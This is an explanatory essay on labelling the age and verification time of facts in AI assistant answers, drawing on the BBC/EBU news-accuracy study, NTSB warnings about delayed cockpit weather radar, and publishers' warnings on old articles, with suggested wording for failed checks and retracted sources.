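The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI answers about the news, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five qualities, including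 accuracy, sourcing and context.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but does not give its share. The 20% also includes invented quotations and other errors, so it doesn't show how often the answers were out of date.

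Showing a source's date can expose some errors, but not all. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A label reading "BBC, 2006" beside that sentence would probably have exposed the error. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made this error even though it gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer, so a label would have helped only a reader who noticed the contradiction.

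Answers about fast-moving stories were the worst. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that the assistants often combined articles published at different times. Readers got no warning of this from the tone of the answers. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the journalists criticised the assistants' inability to express uncertainty.

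Newer models may do better. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025. The EBU has apparently not published another round since. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many reliably, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The questions and scoring differ from the EBU's, so we can't tell from the results whether assistants have improved since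 2025.

### Which date a label should give

A wrong date can be worse than none, as pilots have found with weather radar. Many cockpits display a mosaic, a single image that a weather service assembles from many ground radars. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) warned pilots that the age on the display counts from when the service created the mosaic. The radar observations are older, because collecting and combining the data takes time. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that an updated mosaic may not include new data from every radar, so a new image can show old weather.

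AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* describes a crash the NTSB cited, near Bryan, Texas, on 19 December 2011. The pilot of a small Piper was diverting to avoid bad weather. The radar images available in the cockpit should have shown the plane staying clear of rain, but it flew into a growing shower and broke up, killing all five people on board. The last three images should have displayed an age of one minute, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. In extreme cases the gap between the displayed and actual age can reach 15 to 20 minutes, though the NTSB called this atypical.

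The label correctly gave the age of the mosaic, but pilots needed the age of the weather. An AI answer has the same problem if its label counts from when the agent wrote the answer or fetched the page. In the story of Adler and Brandt, a user asks at 15:00 on Tuesday 6 October who the transport minister is, and the agent relies on Monday's newspaper article:

| Label beside "Adler is transport minister" | What the date refers to | What a user may wrongly conclude |
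|---|---|---|
| "As of 6 October, 15:00" | The writing of the answer | The agent has just checked who is minister |
| "Retrieved 6 October, 11:50" | The crawler's download of the article | Someone confirmed the name that morning |
| "Updated 6 October" | The newspaper's correction of a rail fare | The newspaper checked the name again |
| "From an article of 5 October, not checked since" | The article's publication | Little |

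For a claim about the present, the label should give the verification time, meaning when someone last confirmed the claim with its authoritative source. If the agent doesn't know that time, it can give the source date, as in the last row, and say that it has not checked the claim. The retrieval time is a good substitute only when the page is the authoritative source. For a claim about the past, users need to know when the fact was true, as in "Adler was minister until 6 October".

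Replacing a misleading date is better than explaining it. Pilots have long had ample guidance on radar delays, yet a writer for Aviation Week found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis involved this kind of radar display. The delay may not have caused all of them.

In an experiment on radar timestamps, 21 participants were fastest and most accurate when images were labelled with an age (such as "7 minutes") rather than a clock time or Coordinated Universal Time, whether the delay was short or long. But an age written into an answer will be wrong if the user saves the text and reads it later. An app can avoid this by storing the date and time and calculating the age each time it displays the answer, for example "checked 6 October, 14:55 (5 minutes ago)". Text that users will copy into an email should give the date without the age.

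### Whether people notice age labels

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a date beside a claim in an AI answer changes what users believe or do. Studies of vaguer statements of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", can't settle this, because a date gives readers something to judge and those statements don't. The nearest evidence comes from news publishers and social networks, and mostly describes what they tried rather than how well it worked.

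The Guardian used to put a small warning under the time stamp of old articles. The journalist Tobitt reports that it later moved the warning above the headline and highlighted it in yellow, so that readers wouldn't mistake old stories for new ones. Editors seem to have thought readers were missing the smaller label.

A warning on the page also didn't reach people who never opened it. BBC News' *Guardian to flag old news on social media* reports that social networks displayed a story's headline, picture and summary without its date, and that a six-year-old Guardian story about horse meat in supermarket products seemed to go viral every February. The Guardian therefore added the year to the picture itself, so that people would see it when the story was shared. AI answers also separate claims from the pages that show their dates, which is a reason to put the date in the answer as well as on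 the linked page.

Facebook's *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share* (2020) announced a notice that appears when someone clicks the share button on a news article more than 90 days old. The person can still share the article, and articles from recognised health bodies, such as the World Health Organization, don't trigger the notice. Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content* still describes the feature, but there seem to be no published figures on how many people change their minds after seeing it.

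Surveys suggest that many people would not look for a date. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. A precise time might even increase misplaced trust, because "Checked at 14:55" looks reassuring even if the agent checked a blog that copied an old article.

A developer could test date labels by giving two groups of users the same answers, some of them outdated, and showing the labels to only one group. The test should measure how often users in each group recheck outdated answers and how often they recheck current ones. If the labels doubled both rates, they would mostly waste users' time.

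### Four ways to show age

| Design | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date beside each claim | Answers that mix old and new information | Clutter, which readers may learn to ignore |
| One "as of" date for the whole answer | Answers from a single source | Hides differences between the inputs |
| A warning only when age matters | Everyday questions | Users may take the absence of a warning as proof that the answer is current |
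| An offer to check again | Checks that are slow, expensive or need the user's permission | Leaves the decision to someone who may not know how fast the fact changes |

A single date works badly for an answer that combines inputs of different ages. Showing the newest input's date makes older inputs look recent. Showing the oldest date follows the cautious rule that an answer is no fresher than its oldest input, but it can make a price from five minutes ago look three months old. Radar mosaics have the same problem. At one moment in December 2017, the data behind one mosaic were three to four minutes old over central Louisiana and more than 13 minutes old around the point where Louisiana, Arkansas and Texas meet. A pilot would need the age of the data for the area ahead, just as a user needs the age of the claim they intend to rely on.

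An agent that can easily check again should do so instead of offering to. When a search would be far less trouble than an error, asking for permission wastes the user's time. Offering makes sense when the agent would have to log in to the user's account, pay for a database or spend ten minutes searching.

### Always showing dates, or only when they matter

Publishers have worried that readers will stop noticing labels that appear everywhere. For this reason, the Guardian labels only old news stories, according to the journalism institute Poynter. The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, adds a notice to articles more than six months old but uses keywords to exclude explainers and other pieces that stay relevant. The New York Times considered warnings on article pages "a little overkill" because many of its old stories are still useful and people mainly come across outdated ones on social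 media. These are editors' judgements, and none is based on a published test with readers.

The argument for always showing dates is that the user may have information the agent lacks. A user who heard about a reshuffle at noon can tell that a check from 11:50 is too old, even if the agent treats it as recent. If dates appear only sometimes, the user also can't tell whether a missing date means that the fact is current or that the software has no record of its age.

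An app can put a small date beside every citation, where readers who want it will find it and others can skip it. It can save full-sentence warnings in the answer, which people are more likely to read, for claims whose age matters. This combination is also untested, but it would keep warnings rare while still showing a date for every citation.

The software then needs a rule for when age matters. Fixed limits such as Facebook's 90 days are simple but suit few facts. If changes happen at random, a price that changes once a week on average is almost certain to have changed within 90 days, while a fact that changes once in ten years has only a 2.4% chance of having done so. A developer can instead choose the chance of a change, p, at which a warning should appear. The formula for the break-even age then gives the limit, with p in place of c/L:

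age at which to warn = −ln(1 − p) / λ

With p at 5%, the limits are:

| Average rate of change | Warn after |
|---|---|
| Once a day | 74 minutes |
| Once a week | 8.6 hours |
| Once a year | 19 days |
| Once in ten years | 6 months |

The value of p should be lower when an error would do more harm, as with the dose of a medicine. If the age or the change rate is unknown, the answer should say that the agent has not confirmed the claim, because saying nothing would treat missing records as evidence that the claim is still current.

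The best way to keep warnings rare is to check again before answering. If an agent can easily refresh a doubtful fact, it should do so and report the new value. It then needs to warn users only about doubtful facts that it could not check or had good reason not to check.

### One answer, rewritten

The hotel calculation described earlier has three inputs of different ages. At 15:00 on 6 October, a user asks what three nights will cost in Norwegian kroner. The agent checked the room price at 14:55 and the exchange rate at 09:00, but it last checked the city tax on 6 July. A typical answer might be:

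> Based on current prices, three nights will cost 4,347 kroner.

"Current" is accurate for the room price but misleading for the tax. Putting "as of 6 July" after the total would make the room price look older than it is.

Before it writes anything, the agent should try to look up the tax, since a search costs far less than the expected error. Suppose the agent tries and the city's website does not respond. It could then answer:

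> Three nights will cost about 4,350 kroner. This uses the hotel's price of 120 euros a night, checked on 6 October at 14:55, and the exchange rate from 09:00 that day. The city's website did not respond, so I used the 5% tax rate from my last check on 6 July. If the tax has since risen to 10%, you would pay about 4,550 kroner.

The rounded total allows for small movements in the exchange rate, so the rate needs no separate warning even though it is the input most likely to have changed. The tax gets two sentences because it could change the total most. Stating how much the total could differ also helps users more than giving only the age of the tax figure, since few people know how often cities change their hotel taxes.

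In a spoken answer, the agent could drop the times of the two recent checks and keep the sentences about the tax. On a screen, it could put those times in labels beside the citations.

The model should write only an item number where a date belongs, and the software can replace it with the verification time from that item's provenance record. If the record has no verification time, the software should insert "not verified" and never the time of the answer.

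### Wording for failed checks and withdrawn sources

"Could not verify" can mean that the agent did not try, that the check failed, or that it searched and found nothing. Users need to know which, because a failed check may succeed if repeated later, but searching again will not turn up a record that doesn't exist.

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The agent confirmed the fact | "Brandt is transport minister, according to the government's register, which I checked on 6 October at 15:00." |
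| The agent did not check | "A newspaper article of 5 October named Adler as transport minister. I have not checked the government's register." |
| The check failed | "I could not verify who is transport minister now. The government's register did not respond on 6 October at 15:00. A newspaper article of 5 October named Adler." |
| A search found no retraction | "I found no retraction notice for this trial on the journal's page or in Crossref's records on 6 October." |
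| The publisher corrected the source | "A monthly rail pass costs 60. The newspaper first gave the price as 90 and corrected it on 6 October." |
| The journal retracted the source | "I have not relied on the 2022 trial that reported less nausea with this drug. The journal retracted it in 2026 because its authors had made up the data. The retraction does not show that the drug is ineffective, but I found no other trial of it." |

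When an agent tries to check a fact and the check fails, it should say so before stating the fact. A user who reads only the start of "Adler is transport minister, although I could not verify this" will miss the warning and may come away with the wrong minister. It also helps to name the source that failed to respond, so that the user can try it directly.

A correction supplies a new value, so the answer can open with it. After a retraction, the agent has to say what evidence is left without the paper and give the journal's stated reason, if any, rather than just call the study "controversial".

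Sometimes the agent learns of a change after the user has read the answer. If it has recorded which answers relied on the outdated item, it can send a correction that repeats the original claim and when it was made: "On 6 October at 15:00 I told you that Adler was transport minister. Brandt had replaced Adler at noon that day. If you have sent the conference invitation, it went to the wrong person." Without these details, a user who asked several questions that afternoon might not know which answer to discard.
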